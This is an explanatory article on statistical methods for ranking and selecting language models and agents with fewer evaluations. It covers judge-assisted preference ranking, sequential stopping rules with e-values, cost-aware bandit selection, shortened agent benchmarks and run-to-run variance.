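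In practice, testers have to estimate the win rates. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, predict the preferred model from the text of the prompt and the earlier votes. Choosing prompts using these predictions took fewer votes than choosing them at random in 57% to 59% of trials, depending on the dataset, where 50% would be no better than chance. An active testing rule that picked the prompts with the least predictable votes beat random choice in only 12% to 38% of trials, because a prompt on which people split evenly gives almost no evidence about which model is better.

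The full method was tested by replaying existing votes from people or AI judges. The table gives the share of pairwise preferences that agree with each ranking, with the share of available votes used in parentheses. A random ranking would agree with about 50% of preferences.

| Method | LMArena, 46 models | PPE, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all votes | 62.6% (100%) | 59.8% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) |
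| Quicksort, equal error rates | 61.9% (15.0%) | 58.4% (29.7%) | 74.9% (11.5%) |
| Quicksort, adapted error rates | 61.0% (9.7%) | 59.3% (21.8%) | 74.7% (6.8%) |

LMArena and PPE contain human votes from Chatbot Arena. With adapted error rates, quicksort used 7% to 22% of the votes and lost at most 1.6 points of agreement. On LMArena that loss is about an eighth of the full data's advantage over a random order, so the ranking was noticeably worse there. Putting two nearly tied leaders in the wrong order barely lowers agreement, so the table doesn't establish that the method finds the best model.

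### Preferences that run in a circle

Sorting and Bradley-Terry both assume that the models have a consistent order. Suppose a third of the prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about translation. People rank three models in the order A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on writing and C, A, B on translation. Then A beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. No order agrees with all three results, and Bradley-Terry gives the models equal strengths.

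Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many circles in their data, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but some circles come from noise. If three models are equally good and chance decides each pair's winner, the results form a circle a quarter of the time.

Circular preferences seem to do little harm to the overall ranking in these datasets. An ideal ranking that agreed with the majority on every pair would reach 63.7% on LMArena, 60.8% on PPE and 75.2% on UltraFeedback. Such a ranking may not exist, but Bradley-Terry came within 1.1 points of its score on each dataset. HodgeRank, which allows for circular preferences, did no better.

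Circles matter more for a sorting algorithm because the final order can depend on which pairs it compares. The guarantee that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove covers only errors in the votes. Under it, the algorithm gives the same order as it would if it knew the true winner of every pair, but when there are circles, a different algorithm could give another order.

A judge can also contradict itself on a single prompt, for example by preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, have a language model reword each prompt in several ways and collect the judge's preferences for each wording. They discard the wordings that produce too many of these cycles and fit the Bradley-Terry or Davidson model to the rest. This can make a ranking more consistent, but it adds model runs and judge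 calls. Discarding wordings could also change what the ranking measures if cycles are more common on some kinds of prompt than others.

### Adding a judge's predictions to the votes

Leaderboards often have too few votes to support the order they display. Sargent and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena's mathematics ranking in October 2026. The data were consistent with the first-place model having any rank from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

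PP-Rank combines human votes with a judge model's predictions on prompts that have no votes. As in other prediction-powered methods, the human votes correct the judge's bias, and the method gives the judge less weight when its predictions are poor.

PP-Rank also corrects for unequal sampling, which can distort a ranking when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit perfectly. In the example with coding, writing and translation, if a platform shows A against B eight times as often as either other pair, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. If the platform shows B against C most often, B comes first. More votes would not remove the difference. Like PP-LUCB, PP-Rank divides each vote's contribution by the chance of collecting it, so every pair counts equally.

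Sargent and colleagues tested this on ten models with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that had only judge predictions. The sampling rule used 90% of the votes on the five models that seemed strongest. The 90% confidence interval for the least reliable pair contained the true difference only 40% of the time without the correction for unequal sampling, compared with 88% with it.

The next experiment measured how often each method gathered strong enough evidence to certify the best model. Equal sampling did so in 38% of trials. A rule that favored models when it was still unclear whether they were the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. The table compares further results with and without the judge.

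| Result | Votes only | Votes and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B certified as one of the three weakest | 65.5% | 88.5% |
| Mixtral certified as better than Ministral | 50.5% | 66.2% |
| Estimated order of all ten exactly right | 28.6% | 35.7% |

To certify that a model is in the top k, PP-Rank counts the models that are certainly worse than it. For example, if seven of the ten models are certainly worse than Yi-34B, it must rank third or higher. PP-Rank can therefore certify a shortlist without ranking the models in it.

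Even with the judge, PP-Rank found the exact order of ten models in only about a third of the trials, despite 10,000 votes for just 45 pairs. The votes were also simulated, using a reward model that scores how much people are likely to prefer an answer. Real voters may disagree with the judge more than the reward model did, so the judge may help less on a live platform.

A good judge also lets a platform show expensive models less often. In a separate simulation with four models, this kept precision about the same and cut costs by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one. Sargent and colleagues prove that when votes are noisy, every pair must keep some chance of being matched to preserve the usual precision.

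### Do votes favor correct answers?

People and judge models may prefer long or attractively formatted answers, so a ranking based on preferences could reward style instead of quality. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, ranking 10 to 27 models on each. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and asked a judge, usually the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which of two models' answers was more likely to be correct, without showing it the answer key. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these judgments and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

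On four of the benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The abstract gives 0.9 for all five, but on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, 20% of the pairs were in the wrong order. That result is still notable because the judge answered only 4.9% of these questions correctly. When the same judge graded each answer separately as right or wrong, 38% of the pairs were in the wrong order. With a stronger judge, OpenAI's o3, grading answers separately did slightly better on average than comparing pairs, and it takes fewer judge calls.

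Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own developer's models changed the rankings very little. This is surprising because in 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. These comparisons alone ranked the models fairly well, with 16% of model pairs in the wrong order.

One explanation is echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for a model repeating itself after its final answer. Weaker models do this more often. When two answers were both right or both wrong, adding echo to the first cut the chance that the judge preferred it from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, echo had no clear effect.

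The study is limited evidence about close rankings because Remeli and Hardt removed one of any two models whose accuracies were within a point of each other, and such pairs are the hardest to order. They report that putting the removed models back on GSM8K had a limited effect on the correlation, but, as with short tests, a high overall correlation is weak evidence about close pairs. The study is also weak evidence about human votes on essays or advice, because it covers only questions with a right answer and judges that are language models.

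Remeli and Hardt did not test what happens when developers train their models to win comparisons. A developer who removed echo from a weak model would probably raise its position without making its answers more accurate.

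## When can testing stop, and how should unequal prices be handled?

Most of the methods so far use a budget that the tester sets before knowing how close the models are. Stopping once the leader is clear would be easier, but ordinary significance tests give too many false alarms when testers keep checking the results as they come in.

### Looking at the results more than once

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models if the tester applies it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tester checks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data.

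Checking the results more often raises the false alarm rate. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), the rate was 37.6% with 100 checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that it reaches 100% with unlimited data, so someone who keeps testing will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical models.

Suppose models A and B answer the same items in random order, and the tester checks the results after every 100 items. If only A is right on a items and only B is right on b items, the test statistic is z = (a − b) / √(a + b). In an ordinary 5% test, the difference is significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

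| Items | Only A right | Only B right | z | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Bettor's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 4 | 2.18 | 4.56 | $2.25 |
| 200 | 19 | 11 | 1.46 | 3.23 | $1.43 |
| 300 | 29 | 16 | 1.94 | 2.63 | $2.80 |
| 400 | 41 | 20 | 2.69 | 2.28 | $10.17 |
| 500 | 52 | 25 | 3.08 | 2.04 | $24.75 |

A tester who stops at the first significant result stops after 100 items and reports a 9-point lead. After 200 items the difference is no longer significant, and after 500 the lead is 5.4 points. Stopping when chance happens to favor one model also exaggerates its lead.

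### Group sequential tests

The oldest remedy, which comes from clinical trials, is to fix the number of looks in advance and raise the limit for z so that the false alarm rate across all looks combined is 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic ways to do this. Pocock's rule uses the same limit at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very high limit and lowers it at each look, as the table shows.

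Both rules stop after 400 items in the example. If the models are close, testing may run to the last look. Because the limits are stricter, the tester needs a larger maximum sample for the same chance of detecting a real gap. With five looks, the increase is about 23% for Pocock's rule and 3% for O'Brien–Fleming, but Pocock's rule stops sooner when the gap is large.

### Evidence as a bet

The limits in a group sequential test depend on the planned looks, so a tester who decides to add another 500 items loses the guarantee on the error rate. E-values allow any number of looks and any reason for stopping. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no real difference.

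The last column of the table shows how this works. A bettor starts with $1 and puts 50 cents on each model. On each item, the money on A grows by 20% if only A is right, shrinks by 20% if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. The money on B does the opposite. In symbols, the money on A changes by

new money = old money × (1 + λX),

where λ is 0.2 and X is 1, −1 or 0. If the models are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair and the bettor has $1 on average at every point.

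If more than one in 20 bettors who started a fair game with $1 reached $20 and stopped there, the average across all bettors would be above $1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. The tester can check after every item and declare a winner once the money reaches $20. In the example, that happens between the 400th and 500th items, no earlier than with the group sequential tests, because this method allows unlimited checks.

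The tester can also change λ from item to item, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do this in their ranking method. Poor bets make the money grow slowly but don't cause extra false alarms. Betting 20% on A is equivalent to comparing the hypothesis that A wins 60% of the disagreements with the hypothesis that it wins 50%. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that such a test is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s without the limit for accepting the hypothesis of no difference.

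With 20 candidates, any of the 19 rivals could beat the true best model by luck. The simplest correction is to multiply the $20 threshold by 19, to $380. Because the money grows exponentially with the number of items, reaching $380 takes only about twice as many items as reaching $20.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence interval for the gap is more informative than a verdict on which model is better, but an ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each item, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true gap. One way to build it is to bet separately against every possible value of the gap, starting each bettor with $1, and keep the values whose bettors have not reached $20. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* computes e-values this way for the possible scores of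 a single model.

A common version uses the normal curve. Its half-width is

s × √[(1 + 1/x) × ln((1 + x)/0.05²)],

where s is the ordinary standard error and x is proportional to the number of items. The ordinary interval has a half-width of 1.96 × s. If the tester sets x to n/61, the sequence is at its most efficient after about 500 items, where the half-width is 3.04 × s.

| Items | Lead of A | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
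|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 1.1 to 16.9 | −4.5 to 22.5 |
| 500 | 5.4 points | 2.0 to 8.8 | 0.1 to 10.7 |

After 100 items, the ordinary interval excludes zero but the confidence sequence doesn't. After 500 items, the confidence sequence barely excludes it. A confidence sequence needs at least 2.4 times as many items to become as narrow as an ordinary interval, so an ordinary test, checked once at the end, is better when the number of items is fixed in advance.

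### What stopping early saves

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied group sequential tests to published results for 206 models that answer questions about images. The benchmark has about 14,400 items across six datasets, and the overall score is the plain average of the six dataset scores. The tests started with 600 items, added 100 at a time, and used Pocock's limits.

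Arviv and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50 and stopped testing each pair as soon as the difference was significant. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the items. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart, about 24% of the total, typically used the whole benchmark without showing a significant difference.

They also report that a fixed sample of 1,200 items separated only 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for their sequential test. The sequential test could continue to 14,400 items, so the comparison mostly shows that 1,200 were too few. They acknowledge that a fixed-size test gets more out of each item.

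The savings depended on the purpose:

| Purpose | Share of the items used |
|---|---|
| Estimate one model's score to within ±3 points | about 15% |
| Estimate one model's score to within ±1.5 points | about 50% |
| Rank five of the top 15 models, treating gaps under 2 points as ties | 60% |
| Check whether a new model is at least 2 points better than the current one | 63% |

The savings were smallest among strong models, where someone choosing the best model needs them most. In the ranking of five, an average of 2.4 comparisons per run stayed undecided and used the full benchmark. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs, so the 5% false alarm rate applies to each comparison, not to the whole ranking.

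Going from 8,000 items to all 14,400 also helped less than expected. It narrowed the interval for a model's score from 2.9 points to 2.7, while the usual square-root rule would give about 2.2. The gain was smaller because the small datasets had run out of items, and each counts as much as a large one in the average. A benchmark designer would gain more by adding items to the small datasets than to the large ones.

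*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that ends testing based only on precision, once a Bayesian interval for the score is narrower than 5 points. In nine trial runs with 200 items repeated 10 times each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the evaluations and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points. A 5-point interval is precise enough to describe one model but too coarse to separate close rivals. The tool may also not always reach that precision. For a model that scores 50%, the simple formula requires about 1,900 right-or-wrong trials, but optstop stopped at roughly 800, probably because a fallback rule ends testing once the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

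### Ties at the top

A rule that stops only when it finds a single winner has no natural stopping point when two models are equally good, because strong evidence for either one appears only by chance. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* mentions a similar problem with Wald's test, which may never end if the true effect lies between its two hypotheses. On a fixed benchmark, testing ends when the items run out, but by then the tester has paid for a full evaluation of both models, and they may still have the same score.

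The remedy is to accept a near-best model and stop testing once the confidence sequence rules out that any rival beats the leader by more than a tolerance ε. If two models are equally good on the wider population of tasks and disagree on 10% of the items, the formula above gives about 2,300 items to certify that neither is more than 2 points better, and about 9,200 for a tolerance of 1 point. A tester who cares only about the score on a fixed benchmark needs fewer items.

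Two models count as equivalent only if the whole interval fits within the tolerance. An observed gap of half a point with an interval from −4 to 5 is no evidence of equivalence. An evaluator can combine both rules by stopping when the interval either excludes zero or lies entirely between −2 and 2. Pairs that are exactly tied or more than 2 points apart are then relatively easy to decide. The hardest pairs are about 1 point apart, because the interval has to shrink to ±1 before either rule applies. In the Arviv data, the 2-point margin let testing stop many items earlier for pairs with almost no gap.

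### When evaluations have different prices

These savings are all measured in items, not money. Xie and colleagues list prices for 152 models on AlpacaEval. For the same number of tokens, Claude 3 Opus costs 683 times as much as the cheapest models. By their prices, 18 of the models account for almost 90% of the cost of a full run. A method that used only 10% of the evaluations but ran them all on those 18 models would still cost about 75% as much as a full run. Bandit algorithms risk this because they concentrate on the strongest models, which are often expensive.

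Suppose a tester wants to compare two models with true scores of 81% and 80%, and each answer from the better model costs 100 times as much. If the tester gives the models separate items, the cheapest plan gives each model a number of items proportional to one over the square root of its price, so the cheaper model gets about ten times as many. For the same precision, this costs about 40% less than giving each model an equal number of separate items. Giving both models the same items costs about 68% less than that equal split if they disagree on 10% of the items. Pairing can therefore save more than shifting tests to the cheaper model.

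### The Gittins index

With many candidates, the tester has to weigh the price of testing each one against its chance of being the best. The Gittins index simplifies this by scoring each candidate separately. A candidate's index is how good a guaranteed alternative would have to be before testing that candidate stopped being worthwhile.

Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60% or 90%, and a test that reveals its score costs as much as losing 1 point of accuracy. The tester also has an alternative known to score α%. After the test, the tester uses the model if it scores 90% and the alternative otherwise, which gives an average of 45 + α/2 − 1 after subtracting the cost of the test. This equals α when α is 88, so the model's index is 88.

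Now take a second model that is equally likely to score 74% or 78%, with a test at the same price. Its average is 76%, compared with 75% for the first model, but its index is only 76. The tester should test the first model before the second because it might be much better. If the price of the first model's test rose to 10 points, its index would drop to 70, and the tester should start with the second model.

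GittinsEval, the method of Xie and colleagues, applies this to tests that arrive in batches:

1. Start with the same assumption about every candidate, such as an average of 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points.
2. Run the candidate with the highest index on a batch of new items.
3. Update its estimated score. If the batch has eight items and the candidate gets seven right, the estimate rises from 50% to 71% and the standard deviation falls to about 13 points.
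4. Calculate the new index by adjusting the estimate with a number from a table computed in advance. The number depends on the price and on how many batches are left.
5. Stop when the candidate with the highest index has answered every item, and choose it.

A fully tested candidate's index is its actual score. If every other index is lower, testing can stop, because no other candidate is worth the cost of further testing.

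The tester can also stop early and choose the candidate with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation avoids choosing a candidate because of a few lucky answers. In one run on GSM8K, it reduced the number of changes in the recommendation from 139 to 38.

### How well GittinsEval worked

Xie and colleagues ran their replay experiments on Zhou's matrices and MMLU once with equal prices and once with prices from published rates. The competing methods included UCB-E, SySRs, and two Bayesian optimization methods, PBGI and BOHB, which are designed to search among expensive settings.

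GittinsEval often had a simple regret close to zero after spending 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation, and its stopping rule typically ended testing at 1% to 10%. PBGI, the only other method compared that had a stopping rule, generally spent more before stopping. On MMLU subjects with few questions, PBGI and BOHB sometimes chose slightly better candidates than GittinsEval.

When testing stops depends on λ, the setting that converts cost into accuracy. Xie and colleagues chose 0.0001 after trying three values on the same benchmarks, so it may not work as well on a new task. With equal prices, this value makes 100 evaluations equivalent to one point of accuracy, or only $1 per point if each evaluation costs one cent. A company that will use the chosen model millions of times should set λ much lower and test for longer. In the experiments, testing with a value ten times lower usually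 cost more before it stopped, and on some MMLU subjects it had not stopped by 10% of the full cost.

The prices are also rough, because Xie and colleagues multiplied each model's token price by a token count they assumed was the same for every model on a benchmark. A reasoning model that writes ten times as much would look cheaper than it is unless the tester first measures its cost on a few items.

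### Pairwise preferences with unequal prices

When people or judges compare answers in pairs, each vote requires an answer from both models, so it costs the sum of the two. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) studies how to find the best model at the lowest cost. It defines the best model as the Condorcet winner, the one that wins more than half of its votes against each other model. A Condorcet winner can exist even when preferences among the other models are circular. In Chatbot Arena's data on image questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every rival, while Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

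A tester can rule out a weak model by showing that any other model beats it, even one that isn't the best. Gharat and colleagues illustrate this with three models. X wins 63% of votes against Y and 65% against Z, and Y wins 60% against Z. Suppose an answer from X costs 4 units and an answer from Y or Z costs 1. The table gives the average evidence that one vote provides against an even match, p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)), where p is either model's win rate.

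| Pair | Evidence per vote | Cost per vote | Evidence per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.034 | 5 | 0.0068 |
| X and Z | 0.046 | 5 | 0.0091 |
| Y and Z | 0.020 | 2 | 0.0101 |

Only X beats Y, so the tester has to pay to compare those two to rule out Y. Y is a cheaper opponent than X for ruling out Z, so the best plan compares Z with Y and never with X. By the paper's formula, this plan saves 4% compared with ignoring prices, or 33% if an answer from X costs 19 units.

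The DCTAS algorithm estimates win rates as votes arrive, works out the cheapest plan for those estimates, and picks the pair furthest behind that plan for the next vote. It also gives every pair a minimum number of votes in case an early estimate is wrong. On four sets of Chatbot Arena data, it cost 2.4% to 5.9% less than a version that ignores prices. These savings are small, and the margins of error overlap on all four sets.

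The stopping rule mattered more. A variant of DCTAS that picks pairs the same way but stops when its confidence intervals separate cost 40% to 48% less on three of the datasets and 4% less on the fourth. The experiments allowed an error rate of only one in ten billion, which is far stricter than testers need, so they don't show how much the algorithm would save at a 5% error rate.

### Which guarantees hold

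| Method | What it guarantees | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| E-values from bets | False alarm rate, at any sample size and any stopping time | Items in random order, bets based only on earlier results |
| Group sequential test | False alarm rate, approximately | Samples large enough for the normal curve, looks planned in advance |
| Confidence sequence | Coverage at every moment; exact if built from bets, approximate with the normal curve and an estimated variance | Items in random order |
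| DCTAS | Error rate at any sample size; lowest possible cost only as the allowed error rate goes to zero | One model beats all the others |
| GittinsEval | Best average balance of score and cost among rules that choose a fully tested candidate | The assumptions about scores and noise are correct |

The cost guarantee for DCTAS may be a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary test. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that the number of votes needed in practice can differ sharply from such limits, because an algorithm must first learn which pairs are informative. In the example above, it has to learn that Y beats Z before it can use that pair to save money.

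GittinsEval's guarantee holds only on average, so it doesn't limit the chance of choosing the wrong model in any particular test. It also assumes that the candidates' scores are unrelated, although models tend to fail on the same items. Xie and colleagues tried a version that learns about one candidate from the results of similar ones. It helped most on MMLU subjects with few questions but slowed the search on PIQA. A tester who has to defend the choice to, say, a regulator or a customer could use GittinsEval to decide what to run and then compare the top two candidates with an e-value on new items.

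## How much of the saving survives on agent tasks and in real use?

Nearly all the savings described so far come from replay experiments, which leave out some costs that a tester starting with no results would have. The largest savings also come from question-and-answer benchmarks, and they shrink on agent tasks.

### What a replay leaves out

Replays can penalize a method too heavily for picking a model just behind the leader of the finished matrix, but they can also make a method look better than it is. Most matrices hold a single run per cell, so part of the leader's advantage is luck. A method that has used half of the leader's results has picked up half of that luck, which a second full run would not repeat. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* adds that a finished matrix limits how often a method can test a model. Once the method has used every result in a model's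 row, that model's score has no error left, which never happens when the supply of possible tasks is much larger than the budget.

A replay is more realistic when each agent has several recorded runs per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has five attempts per task for each agent, so a researcher could show a method one attempt and use the other four to define the best agent. A few runs still give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for cheaper comparisons of coding agents, estimates randomness by drawing from four published attempts per task. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time passes all four attempts 41% of the time, and in those cases the replay treats its success as certain.

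Replays also usually ignore the time spent waiting between rounds. If an attempt takes a day, as on MLE-bench, and the tester has enough machines to run attempts in parallel, a full evaluation of eight agents takes one day, while successive halving takes three and successive rejects takes seven. A bandit algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next attempt needs 100 days for 100 attempts. A tester with few machines loses less time by using these methods, because many attempts in a full evaluation would have to queue anyway.

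Researchers replaying recorded results can tune a method without running new evaluations, as Zhou and colleagues did when they chose UCB-E's constant. Someone running a live test has to take such a setting from other data, and it may fit badly.

A live trial would include all these costs, but it would measure reliability poorly. The tester would also have to pay for the full evaluation to learn whether the method chose correctly, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish a method that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time.

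### A live use in machine translation

WMT, the machine translation competition, adopted adaptive sampling in 2026. WMT (2026) announced that people would score every submitted system except broken outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop weak systems beforehand. The amount of testing for each system would be set by dynamic sampling.

*In the Blind* (2026) analyzes the scores that the organizers released: 102,060 annotated items from 23 campaigns, covering 48 systems. The systems have scores on overlapping but different sets of documents, so a fair comparison can use only the segments that two systems share. The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged:

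| Entry | Rank when every segment counts equally | Rank when every document counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1st | 1st |
| Machine translation corrected by people | 8th | 2nd |
| The reference translations from *In the Blind* | 13th | 20th |

The reference translations were weakest on spoken material. Each spoken document is a single segment, so spoken material makes up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. The release doesn't specify whether the official average is by segment or by document.

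The released data has no human scores for the cells that the sampling skipped, so it can't be used to check whether a full evaluation would have produced the same ranking. The method can be carried out in practice, though, as the reference translations alone had 383 raters.

Live rating can also create biases that a replay of old scores can't reveal. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), translators rated several translations side by side, the format WMT planned for 2026. Showing three at once cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, but a translation scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. Adaptive sampling changes which systems appear together, so it could shift scores in this way. The team considers the effect on the ranking negligible, which is reasonable for systems several points apart. But the top two, Gemini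 2.5 Pro and Algharb, were within a point of each other in all four screen layouts and swapped places in one.

### Fewer tasks for agents

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests a simple way to shorten agent benchmarks by running each new agent only on the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that all agents solve, or that none solve, don't help rank them. Ndzomga chose the tasks using some agents' results, then used those tasks to rank other agents, including agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and agents submitted later.

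The table gives the average rank correlation with the full benchmark. The random subsets had the same number of tasks as the filtered ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Filter | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
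| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Excluding SciCode, which has almost no tasks of medium difficulty, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. If the remaining tasks take as much work as the average task, that cuts the work by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, far less than the hundredfold cuts reported for static benchmarks.

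Most of that difference comes from the starting size. MMLU can shrink from 14,000 questions to 100, but a benchmark with 50 tasks can't be cut a hundredfold. After cutting, the agent benchmarks have 15 to 95 tasks, about as many as the shortest versions of MMLU. Some benchmarks are even harder to shorten. Testing a new type of network on The Well, a collection of 16 physics datasets, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each, and Hugging Face knows of no general way to shorten such tests.

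The shortened benchmarks preserved the order of agents better than their scores. Ndzomga predicted full scores from the selected tasks, using the best selection method for each benchmark. The predictions captured 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test but only 65% for agents with new scaffolds, while the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Ndzomga therefore advises benchmark operators to report rankings from a shortened benchmark, not raw scores.

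There are several reasons to expect less from the filter when the goal is to find the best agent:

- About one pair of agents in ten came out in the wrong order when the scaffold was new, even with the best selection method for each benchmark. Ndzomga did not measure how often the best agent stayed first.
- The results on the selected tasks are part of the full score, from the same runs. Lucky results therefore count on both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation.
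- The filter suits average agents. Suppose a strong agent has an ability 2 units above average on the scale of item response theory. It solves 88% of the tasks that average agents solve half the time. A task that only 12% of average agents solve gives more than twice as much information about it.
- A 50% pass rate can mean that half of the agents always solve a task, which makes it useful, or that every agent solves it half the time, which makes it useless. Benchmarks with one run per agent can't show the difference.

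In Ndzomga's tests, choosing only the hardest tasks gave the worst ranking of all, because most agents failed every one. A tester who cares about the top agents could use the filter to remove weak agents and then run the rest on the full benchmark.

The saving also begins only after several agents have completed the full benchmark. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten must do so before the filter is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. If an operator compares 20 agents once, 15 full runs and five short ones save about 15% of the work at the median reduction of 58%. With only five full runs, the saving is about 44%. An operator who adds agents every month saves much more.

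### More tasks or more runs?

Agents' results also change from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models with two scaffolds. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from word choice.

An agent's score can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across three runs of a task from an identical starting state. Long tasks have many decision points, so a small early difference can lead to a different outcome.

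Suppose a model has its own chance of success on each task. Let I be the variance of those chances across tasks, and R the average variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), over the tasks. With n randomly chosen tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the model's score is

(I + R/K) / n.

New tasks reduce both terms, and repeats reduce only R/K. If tasks cost nothing beyond the runs, one run on each of as many tasks as possible is therefore best. But somebody has to write agent tasks, build their environments and check them. If this costs each candidate s per task and a run costs r, the most efficient number of repeats is

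K = √(R/I × s/r).

If R is twice I, as in Miller's example, and a new task costs as much as eight runs, the best choice is four runs per task.

Repeated runs help even more when comparing similar agents on the same tasks. With n tasks and K runs per task, the variance of the difference in their scores is (D + (R₁ + R₂)/K) / n. Here R₁ and R₂ are the agents' average run-to-run variances on a task, and D is the variance across tasks of the difference between their chances of success, which is small for similar agents. If D is 0.02 and each R is 0.15, running each task four times cuts the variance by 70%, while using four times as many tasks cuts it by 75%. If the goal is only to find the better agent on a fixed benchmark and every task has been run, D drops out of the formula and only more repeats can improve precision.

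Detecting a small gap between agents takes many runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Miller's formula gives the same numbers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With the same randomness per task, a 50-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points per run, and even a 5-point gap would take about 14 runs per agent to detect.

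Repeated attempts can easily cancel the saving from running fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task, and making five attempts at 42% of the tasks takes 2.1 times as many runs as trying every task once. HAL has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

A tester can reduce this cost by repeating only the tasks whose results vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 combinations of scenario and user. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Repeating only those 16 would halve the number of further runs. It would miss a few unstable tasks, because a model with an 80% chance of success on a task passes it five times in a row 33% of the time.

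Repeated runs also measure consistency, which the average score doesn't show. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and another has a 50% chance on each. Both average 50%, but the first solves 50% of the tasks eight times in a row, while the second does so on about 0.4%. A company that needs consistent behavior would prefer the first, so it should rank agents by repeated success from the start.

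### The winner's score is too high

Finding the best model and measuring how good it is are separate problems. Suppose 64 models all have a true score of 80%, and each answers 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of the 64 is typically about 2.3 standard errors above the average. The exact binomial calculation gives an expected top score of about 89%, which is 9 points too high.

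The excess shrinks to about 3 points with 1,000 questions. It is also smaller when the models answer the same questions and make similar mistakes. If each pair of models disagrees on 10% of the questions, the top score is about 85%. Successive halving also reduces the excess because its finalists answer many more questions. With 64 equally good models and the earlier schedule of 5,944 evaluations, the winner's score is about 2 points too high.

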